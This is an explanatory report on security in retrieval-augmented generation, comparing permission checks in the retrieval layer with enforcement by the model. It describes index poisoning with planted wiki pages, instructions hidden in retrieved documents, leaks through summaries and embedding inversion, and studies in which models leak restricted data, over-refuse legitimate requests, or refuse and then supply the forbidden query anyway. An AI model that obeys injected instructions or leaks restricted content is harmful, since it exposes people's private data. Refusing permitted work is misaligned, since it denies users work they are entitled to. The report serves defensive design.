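# Retrieval-layer and model-layer security in retrieval-augmented generation

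## How retrieval-augmented generation works and where its two layers meet

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a computer system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. Companies use it to build assistants that answer from contracts, price lists, policies and other internal material absent from models' training data. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced and named the technique. A language model stores knowledge in its parameters, the numbers set during training, where that knowledge is hard to inspect, correct or extend. Lewis and colleagues therefore attached a model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia and showed that they could update the system's knowledge by replacing the copy.

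The same arrangement creates a security problem. One store holds documents meant for different readers, and anyone who can write to it can affect the answers. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, gave the problem its own entry in the 2025 edition of its list for language-model applications. The entry, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, covers leaks between users who share a database, among other risks. The 2026 edition kept the category, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

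For example, a company might have an assistant that answers staff questions by searching the company's shared storage, which holds price lists, the travel policy, meeting minutes and an internal wiki. The storage also holds a personnel file that names the posts the company plans to cut. Only the human resources department and the directors may read it. An employee in sales asks the assistant whether anything will change in the sales team next year. Real products work this way. Microsoft describes the index behind its 365 Copilot assistant as organisation-wide, with results that appear only to users who already have access to the content.

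### From the document to the answer

Most of the work happens before anyone asks a question. During ingestion, the system copies documents from their sources and extracts the text. If the system is to respect permissions, it must also record who may read each document, and ingestion is the natural time to do so. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) proposes a design for systems with several tenants, which are customers or departments whose data shares a system but must stay separate. In this design, ingestion labels each document with its tenant, and every piece of the document inherits the label.

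The pieces, called chunks, are passages that the system stores and retrieves as single units. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes chunk size as a compromise, since large chunks bury the central point and small ones break up the meaning. Chunking also matters for security. A chunk from the middle of the personnel file may list posts and dates without the word "confidential", so the system has to attach the restriction to the chunk as a label.

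An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. The document search in *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (2026), a tool that explains sudden shifts in data, uses embeddings of 384 numbers by default. The index consists of the chunks, their embeddings and their labels.

When the sales employee's question arrives, the same kind of model turns it into an embedding too, and the system compares it with those in the index. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in space. For a question with embedding v and a chunk with embedding w it is

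cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

where v · w is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖v‖ is the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result runs from −1 to 1, and higher means closer in meaning. Suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that embeddings had only two entries, and that the question came out as (3, 4), a chunk of the personnel file as (4, 3) and a chunk of the price list as (4, −3). All three have length 5. The personnel chunk scores (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 and the price list scores (12 − 12) / 25 = 0. The personnel file wins because it really is the best match for a question about the future of the sales team. Nothing in the formula refers to the person who is asking.

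The system sorts the chunks by score and keeps the best k, which is called top-k selection. Lewis and colleagues trained with k at 5 or 10. They ranked chunks by the dot product v · w, which gives the same order as the cosine when all embeddings have the same length. They used an approximate search because comparing the question with all 21 million chunks exactly is slow. Many later systems add a reranker, another model that compares the question with the top candidates more carefully and reorders them.

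The system then assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer: the operator's instructions, the question, and the retrieved chunks. Lewis and colleagues joined the question and the passage end to end. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026), an essay on permissions in these systems, points out that the application, not the user, chooses the text added to the question. The sales employee never asked for the personnel file and may not know that it exists.

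Finally the model generates the answer piece by piece, drawing each piece from a probability distribution that depends on the context and on what it has written so far. In one of the two versions that Lewis and colleagues built, the probability of an answer y to a question x is approximately

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

with the sum running over the top k chunks z. The factor p(z | x) belongs to the search and measures how well a chunk fits the question. The factor p(y | x, z) belongs to the language model and gives the chance of an answer once the chunk is there. Current assistants usually put all k chunks into one context instead of weighing an answer for each, and Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, write the pipeline in that simpler form: a retriever maps the question to a set of documents, and a generator maps the question and the set to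 a response.

### The context as the meeting point

The retrieval layer consists of ingestion, the index, the search and the permission checks, which together determine what text reaches the context. The model layer is the language model and how it uses that context, including which requests it refuses, which claims it treats as true and which instructions it follows. Arzanipour and colleagues instead separate a retrieval phase from a generation phase and count context assembly as part of generation. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the path into six stages and makes assembly a stage of its own. These divisions differ mainly in where they place assembly, and in all of them one part of the system selects text and another writes from it.

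The retrieval layer passes chunks to the model layer as plain text. In the index, a chunk of the personnel file has a label that a program can compare with a list of users, but once the chunk is in the model's context, the label is either gone or is just more text that no program enforces. A planted chunk looks the same as a genuine one, and an instruction hidden in a document is in the same stream of text as the user's request.

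A model can answer from its parameters as well as from retrieved documents, so controlling the context does not fully control the answer. On one set of test questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained the answer. Arceo and Narsing acknowledge that their own design controls what enters the context but not what the model learned in training. If a company had trained its model on old personnel files, even perfect retrieval would not remove them from the model.

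### What can be required of each layer

*A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) sorts the harms described in 43 publications into confidentiality, integrity and availability, the categories security engineers have long used. In the retrieval layer, confidentiality and integrity can be stated exactly.

Let A(u) be the set of documents that user u may read, and let R(q,u) be the set of documents from which the system retrieves chunks when u asks question q. Confidentiality at retrieval requires

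R(q,u) ⊆ A(u) for every q.

For the sales employee, the personnel file lies outside A(u), so no question, however worded, may bring any part of it into the context. Because this condition must hold for every q, a single question that brings in material outside A(u) refutes it, and no number of harmless test questions can prove it. An argument about the mechanism can prove it, because if a program removes everything outside A(u) on every path into the context, the wording of the question makes no difference.

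*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) gives a proof of this kind for the long-term memory of a personal assistant that joins conversations with different people. It proves that only items everyone present may see can enter the context, provided that the system identifies those people correctly, has recorded correctly where each item came from, and runs the check on every path from memory to model. No forbidden item entered any of the 200,000 test contexts, while retrieval by relevance alone put forbidden items into 82% of its contexts. The conditions are substantial, and most problems in practice are likely to come from failures to meet them.

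A(u) changes over time, and the system's access labels can fall behind. Companies mostly derive A(u) from roles. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) defines the set of items that each role may read and gives a person with several roles the union of those sets. If the sales employee moved from human resources last week, A(u) shrank on the day of the move, and a system still using labels from before the move checks against the wrong set. Keeping the labels current takes work because, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a policy change affects every chunk when each chunk carries its own access attributes.

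A system that retrieves nothing trivially satisfies the condition for every user. Liu therefore adds the converse requirement, roughly one of availability, that an exhaustive search return every matching item the user is entitled to. Han and colleagues explain why this matters with the example of a hospital, where a search that misses a record the doctor was allowed to see can change a treatment.

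Integrity is a property of the index and does not depend on the user's question. An index has integrity if every chunk matches an approved source, meaning a passage in a document that the company has accepted for indexing. An auditor can test this by comparing each chunk with its original. An index can pass this test and still contain errors, for example if the approved staff handbook is out of date.

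The model layer has no such set to check, only a distribution of outputs for a given context, p(y | context), in which some answers are likely and others are rare. Enforcing a rule such as "do not reveal the redundancies" therefore means keeping the total probability of all revealing answers small. The class of revealing answers has no clear boundary, since a paraphrase, a translation or a telling refusal may give the plan away as surely as a quotation. A small risk per attempt also grows with repeated attempts. If a model reveals the plan in one attempt out of a hundred, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries a hundred times has about a 63% chance of succeeding. An attacker who learns from each reply would probably do better.

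### Four ways to fail

Suppose the sales employee's question brings a chunk of the personnel file into the context. This is unauthorised retrieval, in which a chunk enters the context of a user who has no right to read its source. Security has already failed at that point, even if the model's answer leaves out the redundancies. Any attacker is a legitimate user with an account and the ability to ask questions, which is also how *ControlNET* (2025), a proposal for a firewall around such systems, defines the attack. Often there is no attacker. *Authorization Before Retrieval* gives the case of a junior analyst whose innocent question retrieves executive pay or merger papers because they are on topic. When Arceo and Narsing tested a shared index without a permission check, one tenant's data leaked to another in 98–100% of their probes.

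Index poisoning means adding or changing documents so that the search retrieves them and they distort the answers. For example, someone edits a page of the internal wiki to announce the closure of the sales team in March, and words it to match the questions that worried staff will ask. The personnel file is untouched and everyone may read the wiki, so R(q,u) ⊆ A(u) still holds, but the integrity condition fails. The attacker can be anyone who can write to a source that the system ingests, even without the right to read anything secret. As Mu and colleagues set out, the planted text must first rank among the top k and then mislead the model, so the attack involves both layers. Researchers have studied this attack far more than the matching defence. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues collected, 42 start by corrupting the stored knowledge, while only 4 of their 56 defence papers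 start by protecting it.

A third possibility is boundary circumvention, in which the permission check works wherever it runs, but restricted content gets out by a route the check does not cover. Suppose a director asks the assistant to summarise the personnel file, and the system saves the summary in a folder open to all staff. The next time the sales employee asks about the team, the search returns the summary, and the permission check lets it through because its label allows anyone to read it. The formal condition still holds, because A(u) lists permitted documents and the summary is one of them, even though it contains restricted content from the personnel file.

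Some routes to stored content bypass the question-and-answer path. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 118 papers on defences, 7 of which mainly measure the reconstruction of stored content through such routes. Most of this work concerns embedding inversion, in which an attacker with a copy of the embeddings trains a program to turn them back into text. One of the reviewed studies found that embeddings marked as deleted stay in the index, and remain recoverable, until somebody rebuilds it. The attacker in boundary circumvention is anyone who can reach a copy of the content outside the check. Any employee can reach the summary, while reaching the embeddings requires access to the database or its backups.

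The remaining failure occurs in the model. Suppose a human resources manager, who is allowed to read the personnel file, asks the assistant to draft a note to the sales department about the coming year. The operator has instructed the model never to name affected staff in text meant for others, but the draft names them. Retrieval worked correctly, since the user was authorised to read the file, the chunks were genuine, and nothing bypassed the access check. The model failed to follow a rule about what it may do with text it was properly given. If there is an attacker, it is someone who shapes the context, either a user who words the request to get around the rule or the author of a retrieved document who has hidden an instruction in it (indirect prompt injection).

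The names of the affected staff can thus reach the sales employee through a missing filter, a mislabelled summary or a careless draft. The leak looks the same to the employee in all three cases, but the repairs have little in common. A company that records only the leaked sentence will not know which repair it needs.

### Where to enforce security

There are three competing views on where a company should enforce these properties. One view is that access must be settled before the model sees any text, either by searching only permitted documents (pre-filtering) or by removing forbidden results after the search (post-filtering). Arceo and Narsing take this view, assuming that the model may leak anything it receives. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) also takes it, and places a fixed rule-based gate in front of the model on the ground that a language model should not be trusted to decide who ought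 to receive a document.

Some researchers propose that models enforce permissions too. *Privacy Conductor* cites work on Permissioned LLMs, which fine-tunes a separate add-on to the model for each access domain. *ARBITER* (2025) uses AI-driven filters to judge both questions and answers based on the user's role.

The third view is that retrieval and the model need to be secured as one system. Xu and colleagues argue that aligning the model, or training it to behave as intended, does not by itself prevent poisoning or the extraction of private documents, and they match a defence to each point on the path where an attacker can act. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives a reason to distrust any single measure. Papers that report successful "protection" have often measured quite different events, so a good score on one is weak evidence about the others.

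The views differ on four factual questions. Do permission checks, as companies actually build them, keep restricted documents out of the context? Can a model reliably withhold text that is already in the context? When a planted document produces a false answer, is the fault in the index that admitted it or the model that repeated it? And which layer has failed when a retrieved document contains an instruction and the model follows it?

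## The case for deciding access before the model sees any text

The argument for deciding access early starts from the fact that search systems rank documents by relevance, not by whether the user is allowed to read them. A personnel file scores as high for a sales employee as for a director. Arceo and Narsing therefore require a retrieved document to pass two separate tests, a relevance cut-off and the access policy. The tests use different information, so improving the first can't replace the second. A better search engine would only find the personnel file more reliably. Keyword search and combined keyword and vector search have the same gap.

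In *Authorization Before Retrieval*, Windley argues against leaving the search unrestricted and telling the model not to reveal anything confidential, because a prompt expresses what the operator wants but doesn't enforce it: "If sensitive data is included in the prompt, it is already too late." The essay completes a series that began with *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* (2025), which divides access control between two components. A policy decision point applies written rules to a request and returns permit or deny, and a policy enforcement point carries out the decision by filtering data or blocking an action. Windley wants both to be deterministic, so neither role suits a language model, which generates plausible text.

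An operator can set many models to give nearly the same answer to the same text every time. Such a model would still be a poor gatekeeper, because nobody can predict which of the countless possible wordings would get it to reveal the redundancies.

A model cannot repeat text from its context if that text was never put there. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, a guide to an open-source permission service, warns that if the collection holds something the user shouldn't see, "the model will happily summarize it back to them". Because Arceo and Narsing assume the worst of the model, their guarantee doesn't depend on it. A company can therefore replace the model without a new security argument, and one model can serve every tenant. If N tenants each needed their own copies of M models, the company would run N × M models instead of M. Microsoft's guidance for systems with several tenants likewise says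 that only data the user is authorised to access should go to the model as source material.

### Expressing who may read what

A program can check a permission only if the company has written it in a form the program can evaluate. Maheshwar, in *Securing Knowledge Retrieval using SpiceDB and ReBAC*, distinguishes four common forms, including these three. An access control list names the users who may read each document, which is manageable for one personnel file but laborious for a hundred thousand documents. Role-based access control gives rights to roles, such as "director", and anyone given the role gets its rights. Attribute-based access control compares properties of the person and the document. For example, a rule might let staff read any document from their own department that is classified no higher than their clearance.

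Relationship-based access control determines access from the links between people and things. In OpenFGA's example, Anne owns the engineering folder and Beth is a viewer of it, so both can read every document inside. Carl has no rights to the folder but has direct access to one document, the roadmap. If someone moves a document into another folder, the people who can read it change without anyone editing an access list. Google built its internal permission system, Zanzibar, on this principle, and SpiceDB is an open-source version. Maheshwar, who works for the company behind SpiceDB, recommends this approach for RAG and makes a sound argument that an assistant's index draws on many source systems, so its permission model must be expressive enough to reproduce all their rules.

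### Where the check can run

In pre-filtering, the system first queries the permission service for the identifiers of all documents the user may read. It passes these to the vector database as a filter, so the database searches only chunks from those documents, and then adds the results to the context. The personnel file is not on the sales employee's list, so it cannot take up a place in the results.

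Windley describes a way to do this without a list. The application evaluates the policy with the person and the action filled in and the document left blank. This produces a condition on documents, for instance that the department must be sales or the classification public. The application translates that condition into a database filter, and the search ranks only the chunks that satisfy it. Windley's working example uses the policy language Cedar, whose support for this kind of partial evaluation is still experimental.

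Post-filtering reverses the order. The system searches the whole index, checks each candidate with the permission service, drops the forbidden ones and passes the rest to the model. If Carl's search returns three engineering documents, only the roadmap reaches the model. Maheshwar demonstrates both methods on a collection of two documents, one of which gives the number of paid holidays. A user called Kim, who has access to that document, asks for the number and gets it. After Maheshwar deletes Kim's right to read the document, Kim asks the same model the same question and gets the reply that the context doesn't contain the information.

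Row-level security puts the access check inside the database. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an administrator attaches a rule to a table, and the database checks each row against it before applying the conditions in the user's query (*Row Security Policies*). It excludes rows that fail, and if the administrator turns the feature on without writing a rule, ordinary users see no rows. Supabase's *RAG with Permissions* applies this to RAG by storing chunks and embeddings as rows, so that the rule also governs similarity search. Programmers then don't have to remember to add the filter to each new search. In *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026), a bug in an application's own filter leaked data in 2 of 1,000 queries, while filtering in the database leaked none.

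However, the database needs the user's identity to apply these rules. Carlay, in *Your RAG Pipeline Is a Data Access Layer*, describes reviews of public-sector assistants in which every user reached the database through one service account with broad read access, so the database could not distinguish a clerk from a director. Carlay recommends that the application pass on a token that proves the user's identity, so that the database can apply that person's rights to each query. A shared account is even more dangerous in PostgreSQL because superusers, and normally table owners, bypass the rules. An assistant that connects as the owner therefore searches everything. According to *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026), a paper on separating tenants' data when AI agents use it, PostgreSQL and SQL Server have built-in support for these rules but MySQL does not, so a choice of database made years ago can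 limit how well a company protects its assistant today.

Filtering the search results protects very different things from filtering the finished answer, though the two are easy to confuse. *Permit* (2026), which proposes enforcing permissions inside the model, lists both as common ways to control access in RAG. Post-filtering removes the personnel chunk before the system builds the context, so if the check works, no unauthorised retrieval takes place. Redacting the answer leaves the chunk in the context, so the redactor has to catch its contents in the output. It may delete the names of the affected staff and miss a sentence saying that the northern office should expect a difficult spring. Carlay also recommends redaction, but in the database, which masks Social Security numbers in a case file before the text leaves it. Database researchers also use "post-filtering" for a check inside a shared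 index, where users may still infer things about hidden rows, as *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) explains.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* ranks post-filtering as the weakest of three patterns for keeping forbidden text from the model, because the database has already returned the forbidden chunk and only a single filter can block it. One study reviewed by Liu and colleagues found that systems that checked permissions after searching still exposed forbidden text in most queries.

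### What a late filter throws away

Even when it leaks nothing, post-filtering can leave the model with too few chunks. Suppose the sales employee may read 3% of the chunks in the index, and that permission is unrelated to relevance, so each search result has a 3% chance of being readable. A search for the best 10 chunks then leaves 10 × 0.03 = 0.3 usable ones on average. In about 74% of searches (0.97¹⁰), all 10 are forbidden and the model receives no documents. To keep 10 on average, the system has to fetch 10 / 0.03 ≈ 333, and even then nearly half of the searches would leave fewer than 10. To have at least 10 left in 95% of searches, it would need to fetch a little over 500.

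OpenFGA advises developers who filter after the search to request two or three times as many candidates as they need. For this employee, that means requesting 20 or 30 candidates, and the filter would keep fewer than one on average. The advice suits users who are allowed to read a third to a half of what the search returns.

The same arithmetic applies inside databases. pgEdge's *Filtering* reproduces the documentation of pgvector, PostgreSQL's vector search extension. With an approximate index, pgvector scans the index first and then applies the filter. The scan yields 40 candidates by default, so if 10% of rows meet the condition, about 4 remain. A row-level rule is in effect another such condition, so a system can keep every forbidden row inside the database and still lose results as a post-filter does. Operators can avoid this by switching on a newer option that continues the scan when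 too few rows pass.

In a real company, permission and relevance are usually related. People in sales mostly ask about sales and can probably open many of the best matches, so the loss will often be smaller than you would expect from the 3% figure. The question about next year's sales team is harder because its closest matches are restricted.

Arceo and Narsing tested a database that could not filter during the search. They fetched five times as many chunks as they needed, removed the forbidden ones, and measured recall, defined here as the share of the correct chunks that made it into the final five. Recall was 1.000 with 100 chunks in the index, 0.100 with 1,000, 0.010 with 10,000 and 0.002 with 50,000. Nothing leaked at any size, but an assistant with a recall of 0.002 is useless, and the user sees only that it found nothing. Databases that filter during the search kept recall at 1.000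 throughout.

### The price of filtering first

Pre-filtering avoids this loss but has its own drawbacks, starting with the length of the permission list. OpenFGA's *Search With Permissions* suggests lists of identifiers for users with access to about 1,000 documents. Far beyond that, the system must page through the whole list before it can search, because the best match may be on a page it has not fetched. In Google Drive, for example, a user may have access to too many files to list, but those files may still be such a small share of the total that filtering after the search works poorly too. OpenFGA's advice is not entirely consistent, since *RAG Authorization* recommends the list for larger collections, where one call replaces many separate checks.

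For the difficult case, OpenFGA suggests filtering by something coarser, such as folders, or keeping a local copy of the permissions and updating it from a feed of changes. Windley's condition stays short no matter how many documents it covers, but it shifts work to ingestion, when the system has to tag every chunk with each attribute the policy might use.

If documents come from Google Drive or SharePoint, the company has to synchronise both the documents and their permissions, and its copy of the permissions can go out of date between synchronisations. When someone loses access, a pre-filter that uses this copy keeps admitting that person until the next synchronisation. OpenFGA therefore advises checking each result against the live permission service after the search. This second check catches revoked rights but cannot recover a document that the pre-filter wrongly excluded because its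 copy was out of date.

Even a single database can briefly apply outdated permissions to new data. PostgreSQL's documentation gives the example of an administrator who lowers a user's clearance and, in the same transaction, writes a new secret into a row. If the user's query is waiting for that row, and the access rule looks up clearances in another table, the database can check the old clearance and return the new text.

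Filtering can also slow the search. Fast vector search uses an index that links each embedding to its neighbours, and the search follows these links towards the question. When a user's role may not read most of the embeddings, most of this work is wasted. Han and colleagues measure the waste with an inflation factor, which is the number of embeddings in the index divided by the number the role may read, rounded up. For a role that may read 3%, the factor is 34, and the search must keep 34 times as many candidates to maintain its recall. Building a separate index for each role removes the waste, but the company must then store a document 20 times if 20 roles may read it.

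Researchers have found compromises between these extremes. *HONEYBEE* (2025) copies selected embeddings into several overlapping partitions, with up to 13.5 times lower latency than row-level security for 1.24 times the memory. Han and colleagues group embeddings by the exact combination of roles that may read them, then copy or merge the groups within a storage budget. When queries were spread evenly over single roles, their method was 8.69 to 42.61 times faster than HONEYBEE. They also found that searching one shared index and filtering afterwards is more efficient for users who may read a large share of it. Slower search therefore seems to be a weakening objection to early filtering. Stale permissions are a harder problem because faster indexes don't correct them.

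A company can also combine methods. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an insurance officer who may see claim 4471, which is in her queue, but not claim 4472. Its design filters chunks by their labels during the search, checks the results again afterwards, and keeps the most restricted class of documents in a separate part of the store.

### Arceo and Narsing's experiment

Arceo and Narsing of Red Hat built and tested a complete system based on this view. Ingestion labels every chunk with its tenant. A gate on the server then checks whether the user may query a given document store at all, and filters chunks by tenant, during the search if the database allows it and otherwise afterwards. The server also runs the whole cycle of searches, model calls and tool calls, so the user's software can submit questions but cannot control how retrieval happens.

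For the test, they invented three tenants (finance, engineering and legal), each with 100 documents on partly overlapping topics. They compared four versions of the system, with the gate on or off and with either the user's software or the server running the cycle. They gave each version 300 questions from tenants about their own documents, 300 about other tenants' documents, and 90 meant to manipulate the system, for example by impersonating someone with a privileged role.

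Without the gate, 98–100% of questions about another tenant's documents retrieved a forbidden chunk, and with it none did. The manipulative questions retrieved another tenant's text in 72 of 90 attempts when the user's software was in charge and in 56 of 90 when the server was, and the gate reduced both to zero. Manipulation had little to do with these leaks, because the ungated search returned the text through ordinary relevance ranking.

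The gate added about 19 milliseconds to a search, including about 14 for the round trip to the login server and less than 1 for evaluating the policy. The model took roughly 3 to 7 seconds to answer. Putting the server in charge added about 3 seconds per question, and under heavy load the system handled roughly half as many questions. Arceo and Narsing accept this slowdown when they cannot trust the user's software. A gate in that software also leaked nothing in the test, but a compromised program can skip it and search without restriction.

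Finding no leaks in 300 questions shows, with 95% confidence, only that the leak rate is below about 1%. Arceo and Narsing's stronger claim of zero leakage for any question rests on how the check works, and it holds under three stated conditions: the login system matches each user to the right tenant, ownership labels stay as ingestion set them, and the database applies the filters it receives. The test had little chance of breaking these conditions, because a mock login supplied the identities and each document belonged to exactly one tenant. A company whose documents have overlapping readers, and whose staff change departments, has many more opportunities to break them. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how much leaks without a check and how little overhead the check adds, but weak evidence of how often real checks fail.

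### False documents and authorised readers

A permission check does not test whether a document is true, so the false wiki page about the sales team passes every filter described above. When the sales employee searches, the page may even compete with fewer documents, because the filter has removed the personnel file that could contradict it. Protecting the index against false documents requires a separate control over who may add, change or relabel chunks, which Carlay considers as important as controlling who may search them.

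The access check also lets through instructions hidden in documents that the user may read, because they enter the context with the rest of the document's text. The manipulative questions in Arceo and Narsing's test came from users instead, and the gate stopped them from reaching other tenants' documents.

The check also doesn't limit what the model does with documents the user is allowed to read. Liu and colleagues point out that zero unauthorised retrieval doesn't measure what happens when the user is authorised. When the human resources manager drafts a note to the sales department, a company could tighten the rule so that the system retrieves only what both the manager and the recipients may read. That would keep the names out, but the system would have to know the recipients before it searches, and the manager could no longer use the file to decide what the note should say.

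## The case for making the model enforce permissions too

A document permission determines whether a given person may read a given document. Companies also have rules that a list of permitted readers can't express. For example, a human resources manager may read a personnel file but may not pass on the names in it. Researchers who want models to enforce permissions base their case on such rules. Most of them would keep the filters in the retrieval layer and add a model that considers the user's rights when it writes.

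### Permitted facts and forbidden conclusions

Suppose the sales employee asks whether anyone in sales will lose their job next year, and a pre-filter excludes the personnel file. The search returns three documents that all staff may read. According to the minutes of a planning meeting, the company will close one regional office in June and offer no transfers. According to a wiki page, the northern office's lease ends on 30 June and will not be renewed. The staff directory lists four salespeople there. A model that combines these documents can answer that those four people will probably lose their jobs in June, which is the plan in the personnel file, even though that file never entered the context.

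The confidentiality condition R(q,u) ⊆ A(u) holds, since all three documents are in A(u). Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, writes the problem as a function f(d₁, …, dⱼ) → r that turns documents the user may read into a result r, and asks whether the user is authorised to have r. A(u) does not determine the answer, because it lists documents and r is not one of them.

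The problem is much older than language models. In *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994) described information that is safe to release in small amounts but risky in large ones. Under *Compilation* (2013), a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that should be secret. Databases that publish statistics use defences such as auditing queries or adding noise to answers to stop people from combining harmless queries to work out a secret. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), these defences don't carry over directly to assistants, which combine changing text from many sources instead of computing statistics on a fixed dataset.

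A company could not label every combination of documents as well as every single one, because 1,000 documents form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, far too many for anyone to review. Withholding any one of the three documents would break the chain in the example, but staff need the directory to do their jobs.

The employee was free to read all three documents and draw the same conclusion, so a company may well decide that the assistant can provide it. If the company decides otherwise, the assistant has made the leak much easier, because it finds the right three documents among thousands for someone who didn't know where to look.

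Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, measured how well models block attempts to combine harmless pieces of information into harmful ones. They built 119 scenarios in which several AI agents each hold a harmless table, such as one linking customer numbers to names and another linking them to purchases. An attacking model with a correct plan of what to ask tried to work out facts such as that a named customer was probably monitoring an undiagnosed heart problem. When the agents only reasoned step by step before answering, two of the three models tested blocked 31–39% of the harmful questions. When the agents also tried to infer what the questioner was after, they blocked 89–97%, but success on harmless tasks fell from 64–76% to 53–62%. When the agents instead pooled their records of past questions and each had a veto, they blocked 86–90%, and success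 on harmless tasks was 66–70%.

These were separate agents, not a RAG system, but pooling records would probably help in RAG too. An employee can ask about office closures on Monday and about the northern office's staff on Tuesday, and a check that judges each question alone would pass both.

The two better defences also gave the agents a list of sensitive items, which causes problems in a company. An instruction not to reveal that the northern sales staff will be made redundant puts the secret into the context of every conversation. A vaguer instruction not to discuss job losses avoids this, but it also blocks questions about the published redundancy policy.

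### Documents with several audiences

The minutes of a directors' meeting might contain next year's travel budget, which everyone is allowed to see, and two sentences about the redundancies. If permissions apply to the whole document, the system must release both or neither. Labels on chunks help only if the chunking separates the two subjects. In *SD-RAG*, Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) argue that ordinary text has no clear border between sensitive and safe parts, and that views of what is sensitive differ between owners and change over time. Mu and colleagues describe a design that rechecks permissions after the search and removes sensitive names and facts before the text reaches the model. A person or program still has to recognise those names and facts, and for free text that is usually another model.

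Sometimes a user is allowed to read a source but not copy it. An exact rule can partly enforce this limit. Microsoft's encryption has separate rights for viewing a document and for extracting its text. If a user has only the viewing right, Copilot won't summarise the document but can give a link to it. Microsoft lists exceptions, including one for its Edge browser, where Copilot can use a protected page in the open tab unless the company has set up a further safeguard. The rule also has no setting for a company that wants the assistant to explain a document in its own words but never quote it.

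### Training and checking refusals by role

In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) compared three ways to make models follow permissions. They used questions about databases, where a program can work out the right decision. The model must translate an English question into SQL, the language of database queries, or refuse if the user's role doesn't cover the tables and columns needed. The researchers added permissions to two public test collections, Spider and BIRD. They gave each of the 233 databases four roles, ranging from access to everything to access to only a few harmless tables, which produced about 55,000 test cases.

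The simplest method puts the role's permissions in the prompt, and the model decides whether to allow the request and answers in one step. In a two-step method, one model writes the query without regard to permissions, and then a verifier model lists the tables and columns the query uses and approves or blocks it. The third method is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples, half of which ended in a query and half in a refusal.

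Klisura and colleagues scored the refusals by precision P, the share of refusals that were justified, and recall R, the share of forbidden requests that the model refused. The F1 score combines them as 2PR / (P + R) and is high only when both are high. On Spider, adding a verifier raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 from 0.80 to 0.88 and that of the much weaker Mistral-7B from 0.60 to 0.87. Fine-tuning raised Mistral-7B's F1 to 0.93 on Spider but only to 0.66 on BIRD, which was not in its training data. A company that fine-tunes a model on today's documents and roles will probably have to retrain it when they change.

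Setups that blocked more forbidden requests also refused more legitimate ones. With a few examples in its prompt, Llama 3.1 almost never refused a legitimate request on Spider (precision 0.996), but it let through 43% of the forbidden ones. When the same model verified GPT-4o-mini's queries, it caught 94% of the forbidden requests, but nearly half of its refusals were mistakes. Mistral-7B sometimes wrote that access was denied and then gave the forbidden query in the same reply.

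Every method did worse on long policies. As policy length rose from about 2,700 to about 22,700 characters, F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.63 for the prompt, from 0.90 to 0.69 for the verifier and from 0.77 to 0.55 for the fine-tuned model. Klisura and colleagues also report that leakage on long policies reached 33% with the verifier and 40% with fine-tuning, but these figures are doubtful. The verifier's recall on the same policies was 0.974, which should mean that only 2.6% of forbidden requests got through, so one of the two numbers must be mislabeled. The fine-tuned model's F1 on long policies also doesn't match the value calculated from its precision and recall.

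The models were small or already dated, and current ones would probably do better. A more lasting problem is that a program produced the correct decisions by comparing each query with the permission list, and a company that has such a program can run it instead of relying on the model. Klisura and colleagues also tested a harder case, in which the model had to fully grant, partly grant or reject requests made in everyday language within an organisation. GPT-4o-mini did far worse on these requests, which are closer to what a document assistant receives. Its average F1 was between 0.20 and 0.29 in one step, and between 0.25 and 0.38 with a verifier.

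### Changing the model's internal state

*Permit* acts inside the model as it generates text. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers. The researchers gave models the same question and documents with and without a statement of the user's access level, then subtracted one hidden state from the other. Related permissions shifted the state in similar directions. In one model, 13 of a possible 3,584 directions accounted for 80% of the variation in these shifts.

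The method learns a small set of such directions, written as the rows of a matrix R. It reads off the part of the hidden state h that lies along them, z = Rh, and applies a transformation trained for the user's permission level, which turns z into z̃. It then puts the change back:

h′ = h + α Rᵀ(z̃ − z)

The number α sets the strength of the change, which leaves the rest of the hidden state and the model's parameters as they were. An α of about 0.5 worked best, since the model still revealed secrets when the change was weaker and also withheld information the user was entitled to when it was stronger.

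The test used hospital records and four roles, each with four permission levels. Leakage is the share of answers that disclosed something above the user's level, and F1 here measures how well the answers gave the permitted facts.

| Method | Leakage, Llama 3.1 8B | F1 | Leakage, Qwen2.5 7B | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission rule | 96.8% | 0.85 | 97.0% | 0.77 |
| Rule in the prompt | 9.0% | 0.83 | 42.2% | 0.54 |
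| *Permit*, better version | 0.0% | 0.83 | 2.5% | 0.80 |

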